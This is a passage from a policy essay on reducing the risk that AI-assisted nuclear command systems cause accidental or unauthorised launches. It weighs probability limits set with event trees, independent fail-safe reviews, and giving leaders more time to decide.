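With independent safeguards, the design just meets the proposed limit for this one kind of error. If the operators see only data that the AI has already filtered, the risk is 50 times the limit, even though the same number of people are in the loop. The method can therefore expose a weakness that people could miss if they relied on a promise of human control.

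But nobody could confirm the result from experience, because it would take about 30 million years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10 million a year. The eight decades since 1945 by themselves rule out only rates above about 4% a year. An event tree can also miss ways of failing that nobody thought of, as the Fletcher committee warned about Minuteman. Event trees are more trustworthy for comparing two designs, since many of their errors would affect both.

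Saltini and Pan concede that such calculations handle human and organizational failures badly, and that countries might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence or might find even its lowest achievable level unacceptable. They still think trying to quantify it would be worthwhile, because the attempt would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

Their limit also covers only never failures. A state could meet it by disconnecting its missiles, but its forces would then fail impotent. A fuller agreement would set a maximum chance that a valid order goes unexecuted, much as US Strategic Command sets minimum connectivity for its backup radio link. Governments would probably refuse to share that figure, because it would help an enemy work out how much damage their command systems could withstand.

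### Fail-safe reviews

NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other threats, favours fail-safe reviews. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear forces and related systems for ways that accident, misjudgment or disobedience could lead to nuclear use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

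Reviewers can find problems that an event tree leaves out. They might discover, for example, that warning officers have the raw radar data but stopped looking at it a year ago. Past American reviews mostly found problems of this kind. A government can also review its own forces without trusting its rivals or revealing anything to them, which matters now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired.

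A review can become outdated when a supplier updates the AI. Perry World House argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for arrangements made now to stay relevant for years. This is plausible for launch equipment but less convincing for the commercial language models that an intelligence analyst might use, which can change from one month to the next. Governments could repeat part of the review whenever a supplier replaces a model.

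The effect on always failures depends on the reviewers' instructions. If their only task is to prevent unwanted use, they will tend to recommend more checks, and crews may find ways around those. They could help prevent both always and never failures if they also tested whether a valid order would get through and whether officers could still assess a warning after an attack had disabled the AI.

### More time to decide

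A president with several hours to decide could have officers check the raw data or telephone the other government. Faster software can add only minutes. To gain hours, a country would have to decide in advance not to launch on warning, and accept that an enemy might destroy its missiles in their silos. If a warning was false, the president would find out when nothing landed. Unlike a probability limit, this policy doesn't depend on an estimate of how often AI makes mistakes, and a country could adopt it without an agreement.

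Extra decision time would help less with errors that build up slowly. If AI-assisted intelligence wrongly convinced a government over several weeks that an enemy was about to attack, a few more hours at the end might change nothing. Disclosure and review are better suited to that problem because they apply long before a crisis.

Waiting also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because submarines would have to stay hidden and someone with authority would have to survive to send them an order. If AI made submarines easier to find, waiting would become riskier, and a government that feared losing its leaders might delegate launch authority in advance or adopt a system like Perimeter. Communications that can survive a first strike would make those options less tempting, but they would be very expensive.
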